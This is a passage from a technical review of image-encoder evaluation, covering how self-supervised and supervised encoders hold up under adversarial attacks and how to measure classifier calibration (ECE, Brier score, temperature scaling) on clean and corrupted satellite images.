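| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 31.4% | 38.0% |

About three quarters of MoCo v3's 6-point lead over the supervised network comes from its results on universal perturbations. DINO and the supervised network have almost equal averages, but DINO is 4 points worse on per-image attacks and 4 points better on universal ones.

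On ImageNet, four of the seven self-supervised models that Çağatan and colleagues tested had higher average accuracy under attack than the supervised network. DINO, SimCLR and SwAV, a clustering-based method, did not. These results are more mixed than the paper's claim that self-supervised models are consistently more robust on ImageNet.

They suggest that MoCo v3 benefits from its momentum encoder, a running average of past weights, and from an extra prediction network used in training. DINO's teacher is also a running average, so momentum alone is a poor explanation. The order also reverses with small vision transformers, where DINO averaged 41.7% under attack and MoCo v3 28.5%. The ResNet result is therefore good evidence about those released encoders, but not about the two training methods in general.

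### Why the average depends on attack strength

The average over 34 attacks combines very weak attacks with very strong ones. The table shows ImageNet accuracy under some of them.

| Attack | MoCo v3 | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel changed | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps, bound 0.25 | 42.4% | 35.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps, bound 1 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Çağatan and colleagues list the bounds without a unit, but the accuracies make sense only if the bounds are in pixel steps of 1/255. MoCo v3 leads by 7 points at a bound of 0.25 and by less than 1 point at a bound of 1. A benchmark with a larger share of weak attacks would therefore favour MoCo v3 more, even with the same encoders.

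The standard bound of 8/255 is eight times the stronger PGD setting here. Accuracy under the worst allowed change can't rise as the bound grows, because a larger bound still allows every change that a smaller one does. Both encoders would therefore score near zero at 8/255. MoCo v3's 40.5% average reflects its resistance to many weak or badly aimed attacks and doesn't show that it would be a secure classifier.

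A bound of 0.25 also creates a practical problem, because ordinary image files store only whole pixel steps and saving the attacked image would round the perturbation away. Pulfer and colleagues account for this by saving their attacked images as files and reloading them before the test.

The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change to the input that makes the model predict a wrong label, but it doesn't cap the size of that change as PGD does. Near-zero accuracy under this attack is hard to interpret without knowing how large the changes were.

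Average accuracy over attacks also differs from worst-case accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under every attack. One of the 34 attacks reduced every encoder's accuracy to zero, so worst-case accuracy would be zero for all eight models. A plot of accuracy against $\epsilon$ for one strong attack, from a fraction of a pixel step up to 8/255, would be better because it would show that MoCo v3 has an advantage at small bounds but loses it at larger ones.

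### Fine-tuning, segmentation and detection

The self-supervised advantage mostly disappears after fine-tuning. These are averages over the nine smaller datasets:

| Encoder | Frozen, clean | Frozen, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the seven self-supervised | 78.9% | 36.2% | 88.3% | 48.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 80.5% | 40.3% | 88.6% | 51.7% |
| Supervised | 74.6% | 31.2% | 88.1% | 47.6% |

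After fine-tuning, the self-supervised encoders' average lead under attack falls from 5 points to half a point, though MoCo v3 keeps a 4-point lead. Part of the lead with frozen encoders may come from clean accuracy, since the self-supervised encoders are also 4 points ahead on clean images. Clean accuracy is almost equal after fine-tuning, which makes that comparison fairer.

These fine-tuning averages call for some caution because readers can't check them against the per-image attack results. For the datasets they list in detail, Çağatan and colleagues print the same per-image results, copied from the frozen aircraft test.

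For per-image attacks, an encoder's relative drop on ImageNet had a rank correlation of only 0.12 with its drop after fine-tuning, compared with 0.79 for its drop with linear probes. For universal attacks, the correlation with the drop after fine-tuning was still 0.88. These figures are rough because they come from eight encoders, but they suggest that testing a frozen encoder is a poor substitute for testing the fine-tuned one.

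Hesse and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Self-supervised models did worse than their supervised counterparts under linear probes but better after fine-tuning. The researchers tested mostly different models and used only two attacks. Neither study supports a general rule about how fine-tuning affects the comparison.

Segmentation labels every pixel, and its usual score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. Under attack, all eight frozen encoders lost between 73% and 78% of their score on the Pascal VOC photographs. MoCo v3's score fell from 76.2 to 19.9 and the supervised network's from 74.2 to 16.5. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the supervised network had the third-highest score under attack.

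Çağatan and colleagues suggest that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation network on top of the encoder. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The averages are also a weak way to compare encoders, because one of the seven attacks on Pascal VOC left every score near zero and another left them all at about 70 or higher.

Detection means locating objects with boxes. Under attack, MoCo v3 scored 18.4 and the supervised network 18.0 at detecting people in photographs. On COCO, which has many kinds of object, the supervised network scored 12.3, the lowest of the eight, and the others scored between 12.8 and 18.8. The advantage therefore shrinks or vanishes in most of these tests, but not all.

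### Adversarial fine-tuning of an encoder

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether making an encoder's features more stable also protects the tasks built on it. They used DeACL, a method that fine-tunes an encoder $f$ into a more robust copy $f_R$ without labels. With $D$ as the dissimilarity between two feature vectors, it minimises

$$D\big(f_R(x), f(x)\big) + 2\,D\big(f_R(x_{\text{adv}}), f_R(x)\big)$$

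The first term keeps the new features close to the original ones, and the second makes the features of attacked and clean images match. Kowalczuk and colleagues applied this to a DINO vision transformer using ImageNet images, then trained linear readouts for each task.

| Task | Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Output attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classification | Standard | 94% | 1% | 0% |
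| | DeACL | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 classification | Standard | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| | DeACL | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| STL10 classification | Standard | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| | DeACL | 97% | 83% | 23% |
| Pascal VOC segmentation | Standard | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| | DeACL | 51% | 30% | 2% |

DeACL greatly improved resistance to the feature attack but gave almost no protection against the output attack, and it lowered clean performance on every task. An evaluator who ran only the feature attack would have called the CIFAR-10 classifier fairly robust. Results were similar for depth estimation, which predicts each pixel's distance. Error fell from 1.28 to 0.92 under the feature attack but only from 1.79 to 1.71 under the output attack, and clean error rose from 0.61 to 0.68.

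The original DeACL study reported better protection against output attacks. Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute the difference to data, since that study pre-trained, fine-tuned and tested on CIFAR-10. The partial success on STL10, whose images come from ImageNet, supports this explanation. But Kowalczuk and colleagues also fine-tuned with perturbations of up to 4/255 and tested at 8/255, so some of the failure may come from the stronger attack. Repeating the output attack at 4/255 would help separate the two explanations.

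Other defences also reduce clean performance. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) states that no earlier defence improved robustness without harming generalisation, and proposes one intended to avoid this.

### Larger encoders

Newer encoders are not necessarily harder to attack. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that linear probes on the small and base versions of DINOv2 both had zero accuracy under output attacks on all three classification datasets. The base version did slightly better under feature attacks, with 20% accuracy on STL10 compared with 6% for the small version. Çağatan and colleagues also tested DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder in the published version of their study, and found that neither was consistently strong or weak.

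Pulfer and colleagues studied 18 encoders with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. On the small DINOv2, they found that classification and segmentation held up well under ordinary edits such as blur and JPEG compression but failed under output attacks. Their perturbations had a typical size of only about 2.6 pixel steps.

Larger encoders may even do worse in some uses. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared DINOv2 encoders with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters on detecting defects in manufactured objects. The smallest did best, and its lead grew under a 20-step attack at 8/255. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes to the input. The smallest encoder was already known to work well for this nearest-neighbour task on clean images, so the result may not carry over to classification.

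Large frozen encoders are also harder to defend. *Dithering Defense* (2026) includes a test of PaliGemma, which uses a frozen encoder to answer questions about images. The paper argues that adversarial training of that encoder would require retraining the entire model, and instead studies dithering the input image, which rounds pixel values to a few levels and spreads the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD could overstate the robustness of this defence. An evaluator would need a gradient-free attack or one adapted to the rounding.

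## Measuring calibration on clean data

Clean and adversarial tests score only the predicted label. Calibration concerns the probability the model assigns to that label, and evaluators should measure it on ordinary images before measuring it on altered ones.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure groups test images by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With $n$ images sorted into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error is

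$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct labels in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence there.

Consider three classifiers that each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly. The two columns on the right are proper scoring rules, explained below.

| Model | Confidence and correct labels | ECE | Signed gap | Top-label Brier score | Top-label log loss |
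|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 images at 0.95 (475 correct), 500 at 0.85 (425 correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.0875 | 0.311 |
| B | All images at 0.99 | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.0981 | 0.470 |
| C | All images at 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.325 |

Model A's confidence matches its accuracy in both groups, so its ECE is zero. Model B has one occupied bin, with a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.90, so its ECE is 0.09. Model C also has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for all 1,000 images, so it doesn't help anyone find the 100 mistakes. Model A's confidence does help, because 75 of its 100 mistakes are among the 500 images with a confidence of 0.85.

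For two-class tasks, some papers, such as *SCALE* (2026), a study of pathology encoders, bin images by the predicted probability of the positive class instead of by confidence. The two methods can give different calibration errors. Suppose a classifier is 90% confident in every prediction, and is right on 80% of the images it labels positive and all of those it labels negative. If it predicts the classes equally often, its overall accuracy is 90%, so binning by confidence gives an error of zero. Binning by positive-class probability gives 0.10, because it puts the positive and negative predictions in separate bins. A paper should therefore specify which method it used.

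### Log loss and the Brier score

Log loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class:

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \hat p_i(y_i)$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, summed over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat p_i(k) - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\big)^2$$

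Both are proper scoring rules, so a classifier gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. The table uses simpler top-label versions, which depend only on the model's confidence in its predicted label and whether that label is correct. For model C, the top-label Brier score is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09$.

Both scores rank A ahead of C, which ECE can't do. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Rethinking Early Stopping* by splitting any proper score into two parts, calibration error and refinement error. An ideal correction of the probabilities would remove the calibration error and leave the refinement error. Model B's Brier score splits into a calibration error of 0.0081 and a refinement error of 0.09. Model C has the same refinement error and no calibration error, so a perfect correction would turn B into C. Model A's refinement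 error is lower, at 0.0875, because its confidence separates easier images from harder ones.

A proper scoring rule also rewards accuracy, so it can't replace ECE. A classifier that is 95% accurate and always 99% confident has a top-label Brier score of 0.049, much better than A's, even though it is overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that log loss, Brier score and classification error were highly correlated across its image classifiers. The paper therefore fitted straight lines predicting log loss and Brier score from classification error and compared the residuals, which applies the idea of effective robustness to probabilities.

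With a nearest-neighbour readout, log loss is infinite if none of the neighbours has the correct label. The Brier score stays finite, so it is the safer choice for that readout unless the evaluator adds a small amount to every class's vote.

### The direction of the error

The signed gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so it is positive for an overconfident classifier and negative for an underconfident one. It needs no bins, but errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a classifier gives 500 images a confidence of 0.99 and 500 a confidence of 0.81, and 90% of the labels in each group are correct. Its signed gap is zero, although its ECE is 0.09.

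*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. In this example, each part is 0.045. This split is more informative than the signed gap when a classifier has both kinds of error, but the signed gap is enough for many classifiers whose errors are mostly in one direction.

### Equal-width and equal-count bins

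Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size. Equal-count bins, also called equal-mass bins, put the same number of images in each. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) reports that 15 equal-width bins were the most popular choice at the time. Lehmann and colleagues still used them in 2026.

Accurate classifiers give most images a very high confidence, so equal-width bins put most of the test set into the top bin. Overconfidence and underconfidence within that bin can cancel. Suppose half the images have a confidence of 0.94 and an accuracy of 99%, and the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 94%. With 15 equal-width bins, all the images fall into the top bin, which covers 0.933 to 1. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.965, so ECE is zero. Two equal-count bins would separate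 the two halves and give an ECE of 0.05.

The lower equal-width bins contain so few images that chance largely determines their accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins gave less biased estimates for every binned method they tested on simulated data modelled on ten real networks. The advantage was larger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, where confidence is less concentrated near 1.

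### Why binned ECE is too high

Binned ECE takes the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier therefore has a positive expected ECE on any finite test set.

Suppose such a classifier has 80% accuracy, and the evaluator sorts 1,000 test images into 15 equally filled bins. Each bin holds about 67 images. Treating every bin as 80% accurate, the standard error of a bin's accuracy is

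$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{67}} \approx 0.049$$

The average absolute size of a normally distributed error is 0.80 times its standard deviation, so the expected ECE from noise alone is about 0.039. It is slightly lower if confidence varies between bins, because bins near 100% accuracy have less noise. An ECE of 0.04 on this test is therefore not evidence of miscalibration.

The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of images per bin. With the same 15 bins, it would be about 0.012 on 10,000 images and 0.006 on 50,000. It also depends on accuracy. At 1,000 images, the same calculation gives 0.042 for a classifier with 75% accuracy and 0.035 for one with 85%, so the more accurate classifier would look better calibrated even if both were perfectly calibrated.

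Using more bins increases this upward bias, while using fewer lets more errors cancel within each bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows, for the squared version of the measure, that the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error, so the total bias can be positive or negative. Minderer and colleagues found that among their ResNets, after a correction for overall confidence, ECE rose or fell with classification error depending on the number of bins.

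Small test sets also miss real calibration errors. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 images. With fewer than 500 images, the error had to exceed 10% to be detected reliably. They measured error with squared gaps, so these figures are only a rough guide for ordinary ECE.

### Debiased and smoothed estimates

*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating the bias and subtracting it. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes the steps:

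1. Compute the accuracy $\bar y_m$ and the average confidence of each bin, and the ordinary ECE.
2. Draw a new accuracy for each bin from a normal distribution with mean $\bar y_m$ and variance $\bar y_m(1 - \bar y_m)/n_m$, where $n_m$ is the number of images in the bin.
3. Recompute ECE with the drawn accuracies, repeat many times, and average.
4. Subtract the original ECE from this average to estimate the bias, then subtract the estimated bias from the original ECE.

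The 2022 paper replaces the random draws with a numerical integral in each bin, which is faster.

The correction removes only part of the bias when a classifier is already calibrated. In the example above, the ordinary ECE averages 0.039. The drawn accuracies contain the original noise plus new noise of the same size, so their ECE averages about 0.055. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.016 leaves a corrected ECE of about 0.023. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* calls the method heuristic.

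Debiasing works better for squared gaps. Minderer and colleagues show that chance inflates a bin's squared gap by the variance of the difference between confidence and correctness, divided by the number of images in the bin. An evaluator can estimate this amount and subtract it. Roelofs and colleagues found that a debiased squared estimate with equal-count bins had little bias for perfectly calibrated models. For realistic, miscalibrated models, they preferred their own method, which increases the number of bins until accuracy stops rising steadily with confidence.

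Smooth ECE replaces the bins with a weighted average over images of similar confidence, and it chooses automatically how wide the averaging should be. V-ECE, the 2026 estimator, avoids bins in a different way. The evaluator splits the test images into five parts and uses four of them to fit a function that corrects the classifier's confidence. On the fifth, only the direction of each correction matters:

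$$\widehat{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\,(c_i - a_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the classifier's confidence on image $i$, $a_i$ is 1 if the predicted label is correct and 0 otherwise, and $s_i$ is 1 if the fitted function lowers the confidence and −1 if it raises it. Each image is held out once.

For model B, the fitted function lowers every confidence, so the estimate is the average of 0.99 minus correctness, which is 0.09. For a calibrated classifier, the direction of each correction is chosen using other images, so the expected estimate is zero. A poor correction function can only lower the expected estimate, which is therefore a lower bound on the true error.

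Berta and colleagues tested the estimator on outputs from real classifiers, drawing new labels from known probabilities so that they knew the true error. For the two-class version of ordinary calibration error, most estimators that fit and score on the same images overestimated the error in 69% to 98% of trials. V-ECE and its variants did so in 13% to 34%. The default version was significantly more accurate than 15-bin equal-width ECE and smooth ECE, but statistically tied with equal-count ECE.

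V-ECE also ranked models less well in the two-class case than estimators that reuse the test data. The classifiers used tabular data, so these results may not carry over exactly to probes on image encoders. Equal-count ECE is a reasonable default for comparing encoders, with V-ECE as a check when the values are close to the noise level.

### A simulation check

An evaluator can find the noise level for a particular classifier and test set with a short simulation:

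1. Keep the classifier's confidences on the test images.
2. Mark each image as correct at random, with a probability equal to its confidence. This creates a perfectly calibrated classifier with the same confidences.
3. Compute ECE with the same bins as in the real evaluation.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and compare the real ECE with the simulated values.

If the measured ECE is below the 95th percentile of the simulated values, the test has not shown miscalibration. For model B, the simulated values would average only about 0.0025, so its ECE of 0.09 is clear evidence of miscalibration. Testing the ordinary ECE against zero rejects well-calibrated models too often, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out.

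Bootstrapping the test images estimates how much a score would vary with another test set, but it adds noise to the bins just as the random draws do. For the calibrated classifier with an ECE of 0.039, the bootstrapped values would centre on about 0.055, so an interval taken directly from them would mostly lie too high. The bootstrap is more useful for the difference between two encoders on the same images, and for log loss and the Brier score, which are plain averages and have no such bias.

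### Temperature scaling

Much of a neural network's calibration error comes from confidence that is too high or too low overall. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues popularised in 2017, corrects this by dividing the raw class scores $z$ by one number:

$$\hat p = \text{softmax}(z / T)$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. In a two-class task, $T \approx 2.1$ would lower model B's confidence from 0.99 to 0.90 and make B identical to model C. No temperature could turn C into A, because temperature scaling changes equal scores by the same amount.

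The evaluator chooses the $T$ that minimises log loss on a set of labelled images, which should come from the same source as the clean test set. The readout must not have trained on these images, because a classifier is usually more accurate on its training images than on new ones, and a temperature fitted to them would leave it overconfident. The images also must not be part of the test set, or the corrected score would be too favourable.

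Lehmann and colleagues set aside 400 clean validation images per dataset to fit the temperature, and never fitted it to altered images. They chose the probe's regularisation, merged the rest of the validation images into the training set, and retrained the probe. Minderer and colleagues fitted the temperature on 10,000 ImageNet validation images and tested on the other 40,000. They also excluded corrupted copies of the 10,000 images from their corruption tests, which prevents an easily overlooked data leak.

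Each combination of encoder, readout and dataset needs its own temperature. If the evaluator retrains the readout with another seed, the temperature needs refitting.

Reports should give calibration both before and after scaling. The unscaled number describes the probabilities a user gets without further work, while the scaled one describes what a user could get by labelling a few hundred more images. Minderer and colleagues found that differences in overall confidence can hide other differences between models. Several of their model families overlapped on a plot of ECE against classification error before scaling, but separated into consistent groups afterward. Label smoothing, for example, made models look better calibrated on corrupted images, but after scaling, the models trained without it were best calibrated at every corruption strength. Reporting $T$ as well shows how much of the improvement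 came from correcting overall confidence.

### Self-supervised encoders

Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2020) did the main early comparison of calibration in self-supervised models in *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* They attached classifiers for ten datasets, including aircraft, food, flowers and pets, to 13 self-supervised encoders and one supervised encoder, all ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet. They measured ECE with 15 bins for linear probes and full fine-tuning, with and without temperature scaling.

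| Readout | Without temperature scaling | With temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Several self-supervised encoders had much lower ECE than the supervised one | The advantage held in part |
| Full fine-tuning | The supervised encoder had the lowest ECE | DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV, two clustering-based methods, beat the supervised encoder |

According to the paper's abstract, the best self-supervised encoders tend to produce better calibrated classifiers. This is a fair description of the linear probes but too broad for fine-tuning, where the result depended on temperature scaling.

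Accuracy may explain part of the pattern. Encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy mostly had lower ECE, although the relationship weakened after scaling. With linear probes, DeepCluster-v2 averaged 78.9% accuracy across all eleven datasets and SwAV 78.0%, against 73.8% for the supervised encoder. More accurate classifiers also have a smaller upward bias in ECE. Ericsson and colleagues did not separate these effects, and the comparison relies on a single supervised network. They suggest that self-supervised encoders may be better calibrated because they attend to larger areas of an image, but did not test this.

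Minderer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2021. After temperature scaling, SimCLR models fine-tuned on ImageNet had higher ECE than supervised ResNets of similar accuracy. More pre-training data did not explain the gap. One supervised ResNet had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pre-trained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. With their 100 bins and 40,000 test images, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy could show an ECE of up to about 0.016, so much of that 0.0185 may be bias. This bias is less of a concern for the SimCLR comparison because the models have similar accuracy.

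The more recent comparisons don't show a general advantage for either kind of training. In 2025, Hesse and colleagues found that self-supervised encoders were probably better calibrated under linear probes but not after fine-tuning, much like the unscaled results from 2020. In 2026, Lehmann and colleagues tested linear probes on four satellite and aerial datasets:

| Frozen encoders | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE |
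|---|---|---|
| Eight pre-trained on satellite or aerial images | 84.7% | 0.034 |
| Seven general-purpose | 83.9% | 0.038 |
| Random convolutional features, no learning | 73.9% | 0.039 |

Most of the satellite encoders were trained to reconstruct hidden image content or to match a teacher network. Six of the seven general-purpose encoders used supervised training. The comparison is therefore roughly between self-supervised and supervised pre-training, though the two groups were also trained on different kinds of images.

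Lehmann and colleagues correctly call the first two groups indistinguishable on clean data, but the test could not have detected a small difference. Three of the four test sets have only about 1,000 images. On a set of that size, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 85% accuracy could average an ECE of up to about 0.035 with 15 bins. The random features are 10 points less accurate than the trained encoders but have about the same ECE, which is another reason not to treat a low ECE as a sign of good features.

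An average can also hide a group of images with poor calibration. *SCALE* tested linear probes on frozen pathology encoders and grouped the images by how many of seven pathologists agreed on the diagnosis. For every encoder, calibration error was concentrated in the images on which the pathologists split four to three, plausibly because a confident prediction is hard to justify when experts are almost evenly divided. But some of this could be an artefact, because binned ECE is biased upward most in small groups with accuracy near 50%. Running the simulation separately for each group would show how much of the difference is real.

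### Tuning a probe for accuracy alone

Rescaling a probe's weights and offsets by the same positive factor changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. Choosing the regularisation strength $\lambda$ by accuracy therefore selects a good direction for the weight vector $\hat w$ without tuning its length.

The right length depends on how good the direction is. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, work this out for normally distributed features. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the fitted weights and the true ones, with the true weights scaled to length 1. If the true probability of the positive class is $\Phi(w^* \cdot x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the calibrated prediction is

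$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{1 + \sin^2\theta}} \cdot \frac{\hat w \cdot x}{\lVert \hat w \rVert}\right)$$

The lengths and the angle both account for correlated features. The fraction in front is 1 if the fitted direction is exactly right, 0.77 at an angle of 30 degrees, and 0.38 at 60 degrees. A less accurate probe therefore needs smaller scores to stay calibrated.

Ordinary training doesn't guarantee good calibration. Li and Sur cite earlier proofs that logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident when the number of features is comparable to the number of training examples. Probes on frozen encoders often have feature and example counts this close. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 features per image, and the smallest training set in Lehmann and colleagues' study has 2,600 images.

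Berta and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for regularised logistic regression, which is what a linear probe is. Refinement error and calibration error reach their minimum at different regularisation strengths, so no single $\lambda$ is best for both. They found the same conflict when training neural networks, where the two errors were lowest after different numbers of epochs, so stopping when the total loss is lowest is a compromise that minimises neither.

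They propose choosing settings by refinement error and correcting calibration afterwards. For a probe, the evaluator trains one classifier for each $\lambda$, fits a temperature to each on held-out images, and picks the $\lambda$ with the lowest log loss after scaling. Log loss can also distinguish values of $\lambda$ that tie on accuracy.

Li and Sur's results support the correction step. They prove that Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the probe's score on held-out data, converges under their assumptions to the best possible calibrated prediction based on that score. In their setting with no offset in the true probabilities, Platt scaling reduces to temperature scaling because the offset is zero. The proof covers two classes and a large held-out set, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for a probe with 45 classes and 400 calibration images.

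Lehmann and colleagues selected $\lambda$ by accuracy rather than calibration so that any miscalibration would reflect "the encoder and probe rather than the regularization choice". That reasoning is doubtful because a $\lambda$ chosen for accuracy still sets the length of the weights. Two encoders could differ in unscaled ECE mainly because their most accurate probes had different penalties. Using the same selection rule for every encoder makes the comparison consistent, but the temperature-scaled results are better evidence about the features. If users will deploy the probe without temperature scaling, the evaluator should choose $\lambda$ by unscaled log loss.

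## Checking whether calibration survives a shift

A low calibration error on clean images shows only that the probabilities are reliable for images of that kind. To find out whether they stay reliable under fog or cloud, an evaluator tests the same classifier on shifted images without refitting any part of it.

### Procedure

1. Train the readout on clean labelled images and fit the temperature on other clean images. Then freeze both. People who use a classifier rarely have labelled examples of the next shift, so refitting on shifted images would make the result too favourable.
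2. Corrupt the test images at several severities. Do this to the raw pixels, before normalising them with averages from the clean training set, because a system in use would have only those averages. Leave out corrupted copies of the images that helped to fit the temperature.
3. For each corruption and severity, compute accuracy, ECE, the signed gap and a proper score such as the Brier score, with and without temperature scaling.
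4. Average over corruptions only after computing these scores. If the evaluator pools the images first, overconfidence under one corruption can cancel underconfidence under another.

ECE alone can mislead because it can improve under a shift while the classifier gets worse. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on clean images and gives every predicted label a confidence of 0.80, so its ECE is 0.10. If its accuracy and confidence both fall to 0.70 under a shift, its ECE drops to zero, but its top-label Brier score rises from 0.10 to 0.21. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) goes from −0.10 to 0, which shows that ECE improved because the classifier was underconfident on clean images and its accuracy then fell further than its confidence.

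A shift can reduce a model's calibration error. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older ImageNet classifiers with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer ones were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (0.094 against 0.038). On ImageNet-V2, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which brings an underconfident model closer to calibration.

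BEiT and EVA were pre-trained by predicting masked parts of images, but ConvNeXt used supervised pre-training and was also underconfident, so self-supervision is unlikely to be the main cause. Hekler and colleagues mention heavy regularisation and image augmentation as possible causes but did not test them separately.

Scoring calibration and robustness separately can miss their interaction. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) rate 15 medical image encoders on both in *CRS-Bench*. Their robustness rating measures only how much AUROC falls under a shift. In a separate analysis of calibration under corruption, they found that confidence can become less reliable even when AUROC stays intact.

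### Sixteen encoders on satellite images

Lehmann and colleagues applied this kind of test to the linear probes they had compared on clean images. The probes were built on eight satellite encoders, seven general-purpose encoders and a baseline of random features. The four datasets each have between 10 and 45 classes of scene or land use.

They simulated three problems, each at five severities. Clouds and their shadows covered from about 20% to 100% of the pixels. Sensor noise imitated random variation in the light a detector collects and in its electronics. Motion blur averaged each pixel with its horizontal neighbours, over widths from 3 to 21 pixels.

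| Condition | Severity | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud | 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud | 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise | 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise | 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur | 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur | 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The two groups barely differed in ECE on clean images, but under corruption the satellite encoders had the higher ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. Almost every classifier was overconfident. At cloud severity 3, average confidence was roughly 0.69, about twice the accuracy.

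On the two datasets with light bands beyond red, green and blue, Lehmann and colleagues gave each encoder whichever set of bands made it most accurate. On the other two, every encoder received the same colour images. ECE on these colour-only datasets rose between clean images and cloud severity 3, from 0.023 to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and from 0.024 to 0.25 for the general ones. The two groups had similar ECE on clean images, but their clean accuracy differed, at 0.884 for the satellite encoders and 0.917 for the general ones.

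Neither comparison holds both the input and the clean accuracy fixed. But the gap in ECE appears in both comparisons, so neither the difference in input nor the difference in clean accuracy is likely to explain all of it.

The groups also don't separate self-supervised from supervised training, because they learned from different kinds of images. Individual encoders give a clearer idea of what varies:

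| Encoder | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud 3 | ECE, noise 3 | ECE, blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, DINOv3 | Self-supervised, satellite | 0.877 | 0.025 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Panopticon | Self-supervised, satellite | 0.881 | 0.023 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| ConvNeXt-L, DINOv3 | Self-supervised, general | 0.854 | 0.048 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| ViT-L/16 | Supervised, general | 0.870 | 0.020 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
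| Swin-Tiny | Supervised, general | 0.835 | 0.064 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The two ViT-L encoders perform almost identically on clean images, but under moderate blur one has five times the other's ECE. They differ in both training method and training images, so we can't tell from this pair which difference matters. Panopticon also learned from satellite images without labels, but it did much better than the satellite DINOv3 encoder under all three corruptions.

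Results at the highest severities are hard to interpret. Guessing would give an average accuracy of about 0.07 on these datasets, and the classifiers reached 0.08 under the strongest noise. ECE then measures little more than how confident a classifier is when it guesses. The thickest cloud may also hide everything needed to predict the label. The milder severities are more informative, although these simulations can only approximate real clouds and sensors.

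### How much of the clean ranking survives

To measure whether the same encoders stay ahead under a shift, Lehmann and colleagues use Kendall's $\tau$. It compares two rankings of $n$ encoders by checking every pair. If $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. With 16 encoders there are 120 pairs.

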